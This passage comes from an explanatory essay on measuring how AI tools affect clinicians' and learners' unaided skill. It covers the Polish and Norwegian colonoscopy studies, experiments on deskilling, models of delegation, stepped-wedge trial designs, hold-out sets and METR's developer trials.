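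The adopting hospital should also consider the days when the AI doesn't work. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, raised the possibility that a cyber-attack or compromised IT system could suddenly take the AI away from doctors who have grown used to it. If the AI is unavailable for a share p of cases, the average effect of adoption is (1 − p) × global effect + p × skilling effect. If results improve by two points when the AI works and fall by eight when it doesn't, the gain disappears once it fails in a fifth of cases. Most hospitals would see far fewer failures than that, so outages would seldom change a decision based only on average results, even though they would harm the patients who came on those days.

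In the same correspondence, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) defend this sort of trade, describing what happened as "skill reallocation". Their letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, is a reply with the same title as the study. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to other things. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning for polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They therefore want hospitals to audit performance with and without the AI separately, and to schedule regular practice with it switched off.

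This is a good reason not to treat every negative skilling effect as damage, but it is a weaker defence of what happened in Poland. If doctors there had put the freed effort to better use, we would hope to see assisted detection above its rate before the AI arrived. Instead, it was 3.1 points lower. That difference may be due to chance or a change in patients, so it doesn't refute the idea, but the detection rates don't support it either.

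A hospital that already uses the AI and is deciding whether to drop it should start from the withdrawal baseline. Its doctors can't undo their experience with the AI, so on the first day without it they will perform at W, and patients will lose A − W that day. The hospital also needs to know how quickly unaided performance recovers after that. It can't learn this from A − W or the skilling effect, because both concern the first decision after the AI is gone.

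If the invented clinic switches off its AI, its doctors at first find 72 of every hundred tumours, seven fewer than with it. Suppose they improve steadily to 80 over a year. They average 76 that year, three fewer than with the AI, and then find one more than with it. If the clinic sees the same number of tumours each year, making up the loss takes another three years. A manager who expected a much better AI within four years should therefore keep the current one. If the decline was mostly inattention and her doctors recovered in a month, she should switch it off. The three doctors who joined after the purchase complicate the calculation, because they have no earlier ability to recover and would need training from the beginning.

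The choice is easier when exposure has been short. Zhou's endoscopy unit tried a polyp-detection AI for three months, found no significant difference in detection with and without it, and stopped using it. W and N are likely to be closer after such a short trial than after several years, but the Polish results are a reason not to assume they are identical.

An evaluator deciding whether to replace one version of the AI with another needs to compare the two versions when used by the same sort of doctors. The choice of human baseline doesn't affect this comparison, because subtracting the same baseline from both versions leaves the difference between them unchanged. Wang and Baiocchi's four effects assume an algorithm that doesn't change during the trial, so they don't cover this case directly, but habituation still matters. Doctors know the old version's mistakes and have yet to learn the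 new one's, so a comparison in the first week may be unfair to the new version. If they pay closer attention because it is new, the comparison may be unfair to the old one. Waiting until the doctors are used to the new version avoids both problems. Even then, the comparison doesn't show that either version is worth having. If the clinic's next version found 79.5 tumours in every hundred, it would be an improvement on 79 but still fall short of the 80 that the doctors would have found had there never been an AI.

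Past harm should be measured against the never-exposed baseline at the time the harm occurred. If a doctor in Poland missed a patient's adenoma on a day without the AI, an evaluator using the withdrawal baseline would find no harm in that patient's group, because the group's own results are the baseline. Yet these patients may have lost the most. If the 28.4% rate would have held into 2022, doctors missed adenomas they would otherwise have found in about 39 of the 648 patients examined on days without the AI, and in about 23 of the 734 examined on days with it. Because that rate is so uncertain, these figures only illustrate the calculation, and nobody should use them to assign blame. Even a reliable estimate would give only the number of patients harmed, and a court or an insurer would still have to decide what to do when nobody can tell which patients they were.

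## Measuring how unaided human skill has changed

Nobody can measure the skilling effect directly, since the same doctor can't both have used the AI and never have used it, but a well-planned study can come close. Its researchers test everyone unaided before anyone has the AI. They then give it to some people and withhold it from the rest, test both groups unaided while the first is using it, and test both again after taking it away. They score every test in the same way. If U is the users' average unaided result and C is the average for people who never had the AI, then

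skilling effect ≈ (U after − U before) − (C after − C before)

Researchers can measure the effect during the period of use by taking the unaided test from the middle of the study instead of the last one. Few studies of AI have all these parts.

### What each missing part costs

A comparison group matters because people's skills change even without AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order according to five clues. They worked unaided before and after a 20-minute middle phase, in which two of three randomly assigned groups could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI reveal an object's position.

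Between the first and last phases, the group with the cheaper AI improved by 1.32 correctly placed objects a minute, and the group without AI improved by 1.95. The estimated skilling effect is therefore −0.63, although the first group's gain would look like upskilling without the comparison. The evidence that the two gains differ is weak (one-sided p < 0.10), but practice clearly improved performance. People who never asked for help, including some who could have, went from 2.03 objects a minute to 3.86.

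Without the first test, an evaluator can't tell whether a person has changed or was different to begin with. In the last phase, people who had used the AI placed 3.42 objects a minute, against 3.86 for people who hadn't. Using the AI may have made them slower, or people who were already slower may have been more likely to use it. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) adds that if results fall when the AI is removed, the only reason may be that people have lost a useful tool. For example, a doctor who finds 79 tumours with the AI and 72 without it may also have found 72 before ever using it.

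The losses researchers can detect depend on when they give the later tests. If they test people only while those people still use the AI on other cases, as in Poland, they can't learn whether a loss lasts. If they wait until months after the AI has been removed, they may miss a loss that people have since recovered from. Assisted results can't replace either test. When Wu and colleagues predicted people's last-phase scores from their middle-phase scores, the predictions were on average 0.22 objects a minute too high for those who had used the AI and 0.15 too low for those who hadn't.

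Whether a study detects a change in skill also depends on which outcome it measures. In the last phase of the puzzle experiment, accuracy was about the same in all three groups, but people previously given the cheaper AI took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 in the group without AI. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss medical trainees who learned with a biased AI and later repeated its bias when working alone. The same trainees did slightly better on cases where the AI had been right, so an overall accuracy score could have concealed the damage.

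Finally, evaluators have to make sure that people taking an unaided test don't use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites data on 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained, while their unsupervised results improved. An evaluator with only the unsupervised results would have wrongly concluded that students were retaining more.

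### The Norwegian colonoscopy trial

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (June 2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian outpatient clinics from November 2021 to June 2025. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. Each doctor worked without the AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The trial therefore tested unaided skill before and after the period of AI use but not during it, and it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI.

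The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies. Its outcome was the share in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before the AI | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, with an odds ratio of 1.43 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84) after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors showed no significant change in either later phase.

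A change in who did the colonoscopies explains nearly all of the gain that the inexperienced doctors seemed to keep after losing the AI. As a group they also kept more than half of their gain, but the odds ratio between their first and last phases is only 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). Three of the seven, who had all started with below-average detection rates, did just 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, so doctors who found more polyps did most of the procedures. If every doctor had kept to his or her own first-phase rate, this change alone would have given the group a rate of 35.8% in the last phase, and the actual rate was 36.3%.

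The figure of 1.03 accounts for differences between doctors but not between patients. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for patient differences only when a factor had first shown some sign of an effect, and the comparison of the first and last phases showed none. But between those phases, the median age of the inexperienced doctors' patients rose from 56 to 61, and the share with inflammatory bowel disease fell from 26% to 15%. Doctors in this trial found polyps more often in older patients and less often in those with the disease, so both changes would tend to raise detection in the last phase and could hide a modest loss of skill.

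Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so the effect of the AI is mixed up with anything else that changed over those months. For the inexperienced doctors, the average colonoscopy in the last phase came 17 months after the average one in the first. If they would have improved over that time without the AI, then by staying at the same level they missed out on that improvement. Pedersen and colleagues included time in their analysis and found no significant effect of it, but the fixed order makes the effects of time and phase hard to separate. They also cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies, which suggests that any missed improvement may have been small. A group of similar doctors who never got the AI would have shown how much doctors improve without it over the same period.

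The study covers thousands of colonoscopies but only 13 doctors, so its results are precise for those doctors and much less precise for doctors in general. Of the six experienced doctors, three found polyps less often after the AI was introduced than before, and three found them more often. The changes ranged from a fall of 7.7 percentage points to a rise of 13.4. A rough calculation from the published table, counting each doctor equally, gives these six an average gain of 0.5 points, with a 95% range from a loss of 7 to a gain of 8. For all 13 doctors, the average is a loss of 0.7 points (95% range from a loss of 4.8 to a gain of 3.4).

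Unaided detection fell by six percentage points in the Polish study, an odds ratio of 0.69. The lower limits of the Norwegian intervals are 0.79 for the inexperienced doctors and 0.76 for the experienced ones, equivalent to losses of about five points. Taken at face value, the Norwegian results therefore just exclude a loss as large as the Polish estimate. They don't exclude the smaller losses that are compatible with the Polish data, whose interval extends to 0.89. The Polish doctors were all experienced, and the rough calculation for Norway's six experienced doctors does not exclude even a six-point loss.

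The two studies also measured different things. The Polish centres counted pathologist-confirmed adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian doctors judged by eye whether a polyp reached 5 mm. A doctor who had become careless about tiny adenomas would do worse on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one. The Polish doctors were also still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. For experienced doctors, the average colonoscopy in Norway's last phase came four months after the average AI-assisted one, and for inexperienced doctors the gap was six months. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone, which would reconcile the results.

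The Norwegian trial is good evidence against a large and lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used the AI for about a hundred colonoscopies. It is weak evidence about short-lived losses, or about doctors who have used the AI for years.

### Randomised experiments on short exposure

Trials outside medicine can include a group never exposed to AI, which Norway lacked, because researchers can easily assign a few hundred volunteers at random and keep AI from half of them. But exposure in these trials lasts only minutes or weeks.

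*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) reports a series of randomised trials with 1,222 participants, on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had the AI, but after it was removed they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Fan puts the loss in performance at about 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to roughly the 34th percentile of the comparison group. The loss was concentrated among participants who had asked the AI for solutions instead of hints.

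People are unlikely to forget how to do mathematics during one experiment. The higher rate of giving up suggests that part of the effect was on effort, as Budzyń and colleagues also suspected in their Polish study. Effort may recover faster than ability, so it would be a mistake to assume from this result that skill declines steadily over years of use.

Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) randomly assigned professional software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. According to Fan, the engineers with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and were not significantly faster at the task. Screen recordings showed that those who engaged with the material tended to learn it, while those who delegated the work tended not to. However, the engineers chose how to work, so the better learners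 may have preferred to engage.

Other experiments avoid this problem by varying how people use the AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied about a thousand high-school students and gave some of them a GPT-4 tutor for mathematics practice. Fan reports that the tutor raised their practice scores by 48% and lowered their scores on a later unaided exam by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues caution that the 17% loss is less certain under a test that allows for the small number of groups, because students in the same group tend to resemble one another.

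*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to change how people use an AI assistant while keeping the assistant the same. In the preregistered experiment, 704 people practised fractions and then took an unaided test. A control group practised without AI, and the others had an assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Some of those with the assistant saw feedback between exercises on how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds of requesting a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of a correct answer in the test (odds ratio 1.51). A reward of up to ten points for solving an exercise with little or no help had no detectable effect on either. The same assistant can therefore affect skills differently in two hospitals, depending on how each gets its staff to use it.

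Few studies follow people for longer. Fan mentions an experiment by Barcaui with 120 people, in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. That delay is long enough to rule out a passing loss of concentration, but it is short compared with a career.

### Evidence that unaided skill can rise

AI can also leave people better at working alone. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, which Fan describes, access to an assistant raised scores on a supervised, unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to write text for them lost their gains when it was taken away. But participants had again chosen how to use the assistant, so the type of use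 may not explain the difference.

An older example comes from Go, where programs overtook the best human players in 2016 and professionals began to study the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues (2023) examined decades of professional games and found that players made better decisions after superhuman AI arrived. Because professionals play their matches without help, this is a rise in unaided performance. But the evidence is observational, with no comparison group of professionals kept away from the programs, so other changes in the game may have contributed.

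In medicine, the most direct evidence of a rise in unaided skill comes from Kraków. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each of six newly trained doctors did alone, without AI. Their training had required at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, and three of the six had trained with detection software. Those three found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found sessile lesions more often (12.5% against 7.1%) and seem to have spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, though more than a third of the inspection times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the software's frequent alerts taught them to look more carefully.

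The confidence interval for the difference in adenoma detection, from 2.9 to 7.6 points, is much too narrow to support a conclusion about training. It reflects the 6,000 patients, but the training varied only among six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to it. The seven inexperienced doctors in Norway had first-phase detection rates from 22% to 46%. If trainees in Kraków differ nearly as much, two groups of three would often be five points apart even if none had trained with AI. The study does show that three people learned colonoscopy with the software and became good at it unaided, so such training does not always produce doctors who depend on it.

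### Newcomers with no earlier self

Never-skilling needs a different measurement from deskilling. An experienced doctor has an unaided record from before the AI, but someone who trained with the AI from the start has only a beginner's record, which nearly everyone improves on. Suppose a trainee finds 40 of every 100 tumours in her first month. With ordinary training she would find 80 after three years, but she trains with the AI and finds 65 unaided. She has gained 25 since her first month, but the skilling effect is a loss of 15, which can't be calculated from her own record because it depends on the 80 she would have reached with ordinary training.

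The only way to estimate how much skill a newcomer has failed to gain by training with AI is to compare her with newcomers who trained without it, at the same stage and on the same unaided test. Orzeszko and colleagues did this, which makes their design more useful than its sample of six doctors might suggest. Shen and Tamkin's experiment also showed a failure to acquire a skill rather than the loss of one, because its participants, though professionals, were new to the software library they used. Studies that combine experienced staff and newcomers can mislead. If AI improves the skills of experienced staff but holds back those of newcomers, the average may not change for years, until the experienced staff retire.

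Selection makes newcomers even harder to study. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for a pattern of practice associated with AI use. A stronger pattern went with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among users on the rosters of two elite competitions, the International Olympiad in Informatics and the International Collegiate Programming Contest. Among newcomers of the AI era who reached the collegiate contest, those whose practice had shifted more towards the pattern even tended to do better without AI.

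The paper's explanation is that the route into elite competition screens people on skills they can show without AI. People who let AI do their practising drop out along the way, which leaves those who learned from it. If this is right, a hospital that tested only the trainees who had passed an unaided exam would find that AI training works well, because it would have excluded those who failed. The data are observational, so stronger programmers may simply use AI differently. Codeforces also doesn't supervise its contests or enforce any ban on AI, so some of the measured growth in skill may come from contestants using AI during contests.

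### A model of skill and delegation

None of these studies lasts long enough to show where skill ends up. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, approach the question with a mathematical model of one person who does many similar tasks. Let s be the person's unaided skill and q the AI's skill, both between 0 and 1, and let p be the share of tasks that the person hands over to the AI. The rates of change are

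ds/dt = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − q)²]

In the first equation, skill grows with the share of tasks the person still does, 1 − p, and grows faster when there is more left to learn. It decays with the share handed over, p, at a rate that depends on Δ. In the second equation, the squared terms are the average losses from human and AI errors. The person delegates more when their work is worse than the AI's and less when it is better, and κ sets the speed of this adjustment. The factors s(1 − s) and p(1 − p) keep s and p between 0 and 1.

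If p never changes, skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), whatever its starting level. With Δ = 2, a person who always delegates 20% of tasks ends at 0.67, and one who always delegates 40% ends at 0.43.

Skill has two stable states if people adjust p to what they observe. Take a person exactly as good as the AI, with s = q = 0.5 and Δ = 2. If she delegates 20% of her tasks, the bracket in the first equation is 0.8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.2. Her skill rises above the AI's, so she delegates less and practises more, until she does everything herself at full skill. If she delegates 40%, the bracket is 0.6 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.1. Her skill falls below the AI's, so she delegates more and practises less, until she delegates everything and her skill approaches zero. The threshold for her is one third, so two people who both start at her skill level end up at opposite extremes if one delegates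 slightly less than a third of her tasks and the other slightly more.

A better AI lowers the balance point. If q rises to 0.8, the balance point is a delegated share of one ninth for a person of skill 0.8, and no higher for less skilled people. The person of skill 0.5 who could safely delegate 20% before would now become dependent by delegating that much.

The harm also takes longer to show up in results when the AI is better. Using the AI improves the work while the AI is better than the person, but this advantage is gone by the time the person would have caught up with the AI by practising. For someone who starts with a skill of 0.4, catching up takes 0.7 units of the model's time if the AI's skill is 0.5, and 5.1 units if it is 0.8. A pilot of fixed length is therefore more likely to end with a favourable result when the AI is good, even if the long-run result is worse.

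Skill always grows when p is held at zero, so a clinic that bans the AI completely and permanently will eventually restore it. The gains from a temporary ban may not last. Suppose a person's skill has fallen to 0.2 in the version with q = 0.5. Without the AI, she needs about 2.1 units of time to get back to 0.5. If the clinic then returns the AI and she goes back to delegating 40% of her tasks, her skill falls again. A partial ban can also fail. If the clinic lets her delegate up to 40% of her tasks, she will delegate the full 40%, because the AI is better than she is, and her skill will settle at 0.43.

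When the ban has brought her back to her old skill level of 0.5, she is still below the never-exposed baseline. By then, a colleague who never had the AI and was at 0.5 when the ban began would be at about 0.7. In the model, both eventually reach full skill.

Almost none of this rests on measurement. Huang and Vishnoi chose the equations partly because they are easy to analyse, and picked the values Δ = 2 and κ = 3 for illustration. They explain how a researcher could estimate the parameters by taking the delegated share from usage records, testing the AI alone, and testing the person without the AI on tasks the researcher picks at random. If people choose which tasks to do without the AI, their results on those tasks don't measure their general skill. But Huang and Vishnoi apply this procedure only to invented data, four periods of 50 tasks each, which give Δ ≈ 2.4 and κ ≈ 4.6.

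The model still has two stable states after several changes to its equations. If people also learn by watching the AI, for example, the lower state moves up from zero to a fraction of the AI's skill, but doesn't disappear. Other assumptions are harder to relax. Every task in the model is either done alone or handed over, which suits homework better than colonoscopy, where the doctor still steers the endoscope and watches the screen. People in the model also choose how much to delegate, whereas the Norwegian doctors followed a fixed schedule, so their results neither support nor contradict the model.

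Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, find a similar trap in a whole population whose members copy whichever way of working seems more beneficial. On their scale, unaided work at full skill is worth 1. As the AI's benefit rises, most people keep working unaided until it reaches about 0.93, when adoption jumps and average skill collapses. The benefit then has to fall to about 0.33 before people return to unaided work and recover their skill. AI-assisted work also becomes less valuable as more people produce similar things. The trap occurs only if lost skill pushes people towards AI more strongly than this competition pushes them away. Otherwise, there is only one stable state.

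These thresholds are also illustrative, but one part of the model has some empirical support. Frigerio and colleagues cite earlier studies of disuse in which cognitive skills had half-lives of weeks to months. If skills decay that fast, a loss within three months, as in Poland, would be less surprising than the study's critics thought. But those half-lives come from people who had stopped practising, and the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without the AI.

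## Keeping a comparison group that works without AI

Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study had a group of doctors who had never used the AI. An evaluator can avoid this gap by withholding the AI from some people, or for some cases, from the start. The quality of the comparison then depends on how well the evaluator divides the people or cases. The comparison also fails if people assigned to work without the AI refuse to, or use it anyway.

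### Three ways to assign the AI

Suppose a clinic has three months to try the X-ray AI before deciding whether to buy it. The clinic could choose at random, for each film, whether the doctor uses the AI. It could instead give the AI to a random half of the doctors for all three months and never to the rest. Wang and Baiocchi propose a third design, the stepped double wedge, in which some doctors always have the AI, some never do, and the others start or stop using it in different months.

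With three months, this takes at least six doctors. The letters in the table mark estimates for people who have always had the AI (A), never had it (N), just got it (F) or just lost it (W).

| Doctor | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | AI (A) | AI (A) |
| 2 | AI | AI (A) | no AI (W) |
| 3 | AI | no AI (W) | no AI |
| 4 | no AI | AI (F) | AI |
| 5 | no AI | no AI (N) | AI (F) |
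| 6 | no AI | no AI (N) | no AI (N) |

Each effect is the difference between two doctors in the same column. In the third month, the global effect is doctor 1 minus doctor 6, the immediate effect is doctor 5 minus doctor 6, habituation is doctor 1 minus doctor 5, and the skilling effect is doctor 2 minus doctor 6. The second month works the same way, except that doctors 1 and 2 both supply A, and doctors 5 and 6 both supply N. If the patients get younger or the clinic gets busier, as happened in Poland, the change affects everyone in the column, so nobody will mistake it for an effect of the AI.

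A real trial would put many doctors in each row. It would also use shorter periods where possible, because a doctor's first month with the AI mixes first use with several weeks of habit. Wang and Baiocchi's periods are single decisions. Their estimates don't use Doctor 3's third month, but it would be useful to a clinic considering dropping the AI, because it shows how far unaided work has recovered a month after the AI is removed.

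Randomly assigning each doctor produces only the first and last rows, which are enough to estimate the global effect but not the other three. Randomly assigning each film produces none of the rows, because every doctor will have read a mix of assisted and unassisted films.

Most published trials could not have detected changes in behaviour. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 trials dealt with such changes. In 189 of the 274, researchers randomised people. In 65 of those, each person worked with and without the AI in turn, so anyone who had the AI first worked unaided just after losing it. Another 52 trials randomised individual decisions, and only two staggered the start of assistance.

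These counts are approximate. An AI tool called Elicit searched for and screened the papers, and one person checked those it kept. In 36 cases, that person changed Elicit's answer on whether a trial had dealt with repeated exposure. Nobody did the same check on the papers Elicit rejected.

### Why randomising decisions gives a biased answer

Suppose a doctor has to answer yes or no about each film, using an AI that is right about 90% of them. Agreeing with the AI instead of disagreeing raises her chance of being right from 10% to 90%, a gain of 80 points. Having the AI on the screen makes her 10 points more likely to agree with it, and constant use eventually adds another 20. If she always has the AI, she is therefore 30 points more likely to agree with it and is right 24 points more often (0.3 × 80).

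If a trial tosses a coin to decide whether she sees the AI's advice on each film, she has the AI for only half her films and forms only half the habit. She is 20 points more likely to agree with the AI on the films where she sees its advice, and the trial measures a benefit of 16 points. That measurement will stay at 16 no matter how many films she reads, although the benefit of using the AI all the time is 24 points.

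This example follows one of Wang and Baiocchi's three models of adaptation, growing automation bias, in which people defer to the algorithm more the longer they use it. The error in a long trial is

−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β

where p is the share of decisions with assistance, μ is the algorithm's accuracy and β is the extra agreement that constant use produces. Here it is −0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.08, or eight points too low.

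Other kinds of adaptation give different errors. A doctor may follow the AI less after each false alarm. She then sees fewer false alarms in the trial than in ordinary use, so the trial overstates the benefit. With a β of the same size, the error is only 0.8 points, because this AI is wrong about one film in ten. If she learns when to trust the AI, the trial understates the benefit by ten points, because she has had only half the practice. An evaluator who doesn't know how people are adapting therefore can't correct the result.

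Showing the AI more often seems to reduce the error. With assistance on 90% of films, the error under automation bias falls from eight points to 1.6. But Wang and Baiocchi's three models leave out deskilling. If the doctor loses unaided skill as she uses the AI, the trial will measure something close to A − W.

### What the double wedge costs

The stepped double wedge removes this bias but uses fewer people for each estimate. Wang and Baiocchi derive the group sizes that keep the worst-case error as small as possible. For 100 doctors and three periods, their formula gives about 22 doctors who never have the AI, 19 who always have it, 34 who start late and 25 who stop early. The never group is larger than the always group because it is part of three of the four effects, while the always group is part of only two. In the last period, only the 41 doctors in these two groups contribute to the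 estimate of the global effect. All 100 would contribute if the clinic had given the AI to half of them for the whole trial.

Wang and Baiocchi also simulated total error, which combines bias with random variation. Under automation bias with β = 0.2, the double wedge had less total error than a coin toss per decision once the trial had more than about 175 decision-makers. With β = 0.05, it needed about 3,700. The median trial in their review had 89. At that size, the coin-toss design would have estimated the global effect with less total error in both simulations, despite its bias, because its estimates vary less from one trial to the next. It still couldn't estimate the other three effects without further assumptions about how people adapt.

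A clinic with twelve doctors falls far short of these numbers. It would do better to randomise the doctors, letting half use the AI until the last week and keeping the other half from using it throughout the trial. This would give estimates of the global effect and the skilling effect, though both would be very rough with twelve doctors. If colleagues influence each other, the evaluator has to randomise whole clinics instead, which only 11 of the 274 trials did. Precision then depends more on the number of clinics than on the number of doctors.

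### Hold-out sets after deployment

When a trial of an AI ends well, the control group usually gets the AI too, which ends the comparison. A hold-out group goes without the AI while everyone else uses it, so the comparison can continue. Statisticians have developed this idea in most detail for risk scores, which estimate a patient's chance of some harm. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors use a score called ASPRE to decide who should take it.

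The score needs regular updating because the population changes. But women with high scores take aspirin and then have fewer complications, so a new model fitted to their records would underestimate the danger. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest not calculating a score at the first scan for a random set of women. Their doctors would decide about aspirin according to best practice, and the new model would be fitted only to these women's records. Women who had a score but took no aspirin would not be a suitable substitute, because the score influenced who went without aspirin.

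The size of the hold-out set is a compromise. Women in it lose the benefit of the score, but if it is too small, the new model will be inaccurate for everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a health service sees 100,000 women between updates. Each woman in the hold-out set loses one unit of benefit, the amount a perfect score would have given her. Each of the others loses 40/n units, where n is the size of the hold-out set, because a model trained on n women makes mistakes.

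| Hold-out set | Loss in the hold-out set | Loss among the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 7,960 | 8,460 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,960 | 3,960 |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 460 | 8,460 |

The best size here is 2,000, the square root of 40 × 100,000. In practice, nobody knows the figure of 40 in advance, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give two methods for estimating the best size from data. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the total loss can be kept from growing faster than N^(2/3), where N is the population. With eight times as many patients, the total loss would then be roughly four times as large, and the loss per patient would be half as large. Hold-out sets are therefore easier to justify in large health services than in small ones.

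They argue that some loss is acceptable because the alternatives are worse. If a service keeps an outdated score, or retrains it on patients whom the old score has affected, every patient gets a worse score. In the invented example, a flawed update that reduced each patient's benefit by 10% would lose 10,000 units, compared with 3,960 for the best hold-out set. But an update that reduced it by only 3% would lose 3,000, so the hold-out set would do more harm than good.

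*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) points out that a random hold-out set can also act like a trial's control group and show whether the score still helps. However, the set consists of patients, and their doctors use the score for everyone else. If using the score has changed how these doctors judge risk, the held-out patients are assessed without it by doctors who are used to having it. This may be good enough for retraining a model, but to get a baseline from doctors who have never used the score, the service has to withhold it from some doctors or from whole hospitals.

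### Whether it is right to withhold the tool

A doctor who has a useful score and ignores it seems to be failing her patient. Chislett and colleagues accept that the individual's interests conflict with everyone else's here, because patients in the hold-out set go without a score so that others get accurate ones. These patients can still have any treatment they agree on with their doctor, but they choose with less information. Where going without a score could lead to serious harm, Chislett and colleagues think a hold-out set may be unjustifiable even for patients who volunteer.

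Asking for volunteers would respect people's choices better, but volunteers are rarely typical of the population. The new model may be less accurate for groups that seldom volunteer, and the groups that volunteer most would carry most of the risk. Choosing whole hospitals at random treats everyone in a hospital alike but makes care depend on where people live. Simple random selection gives the best data and spreads risk most fairly, but raises the strongest objections about consent. Chislett and colleagues note that British patients need not consent to the use of a prediction model in their care, but the researchers think that withholding one for the sake of others may be different.

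The objection to withholding AI from a comparison group is strongest when the AI is certain to help patients, and after some years of use that is often uncertain. A hospital may trust its AI because of a trial done before its doctors had adapted to it. If the Polish figures are even partly right, patients might have done as well if the AI had never been introduced. A hospital that doesn't know whether this is true can hardly call it wrong to test it.

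How early the hospital sets up the group makes a large difference. In the invented X-ray clinic, if some doctors lost the AI now, they would miss seven more of every hundred tumours. If the clinic had kept the AI from a few doctors from the beginning, those doctors would still find 80 of every hundred, and their patients would have lost nothing. A hospital that waits until it has doubts will have to harm patients to resolve them, and even then it will learn only the withdrawal baseline.

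### METR's developer trials

People may also refuse to work without AI. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests the capabilities of advanced AI models, ran into this problem between two trials that began only months apart.

In the first, 16 experienced developers of open-source software chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists between February and June 2025. As Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) describes, they estimated how long each task would take, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. They recorded their screens while they worked. With AI, tasks took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed that it had made them 20% faster, according to Davison, in *Does AI really make coding faster?*

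METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 in which 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

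METR considers the follow-up data an unreliable guide to the effect of AI. The returning developers were estimated to have gone from losing time to saving it, and the new ones to have gained very little, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the people and tasks with the most to gain were missing.

More developers than before declined to take part, because the trial would have made them do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided any task that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed," he explained. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

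METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some people may have refused because the trial paid too little to make up for the inconvenience. Based on interviews and surveys, METR attributes most of the change to higher expectations of AI. But the pay and the tools changed at the same time, so the trial can't separate their effects.

Some developers dropped tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks he was assigned to do without it. Dropping tasks after random assignment makes the two groups no longer comparable. The slow tasks disappear from the group without AI, which makes working without AI look faster than it is. If a developer instead never submits a task, the groups remain comparable, and the result is right for the submitted tasks but not for the developer's work as a whole.

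Time was also harder to record than before, because developers often did something else while an AI agent worked. Some said the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions, which comparing hours would not show.

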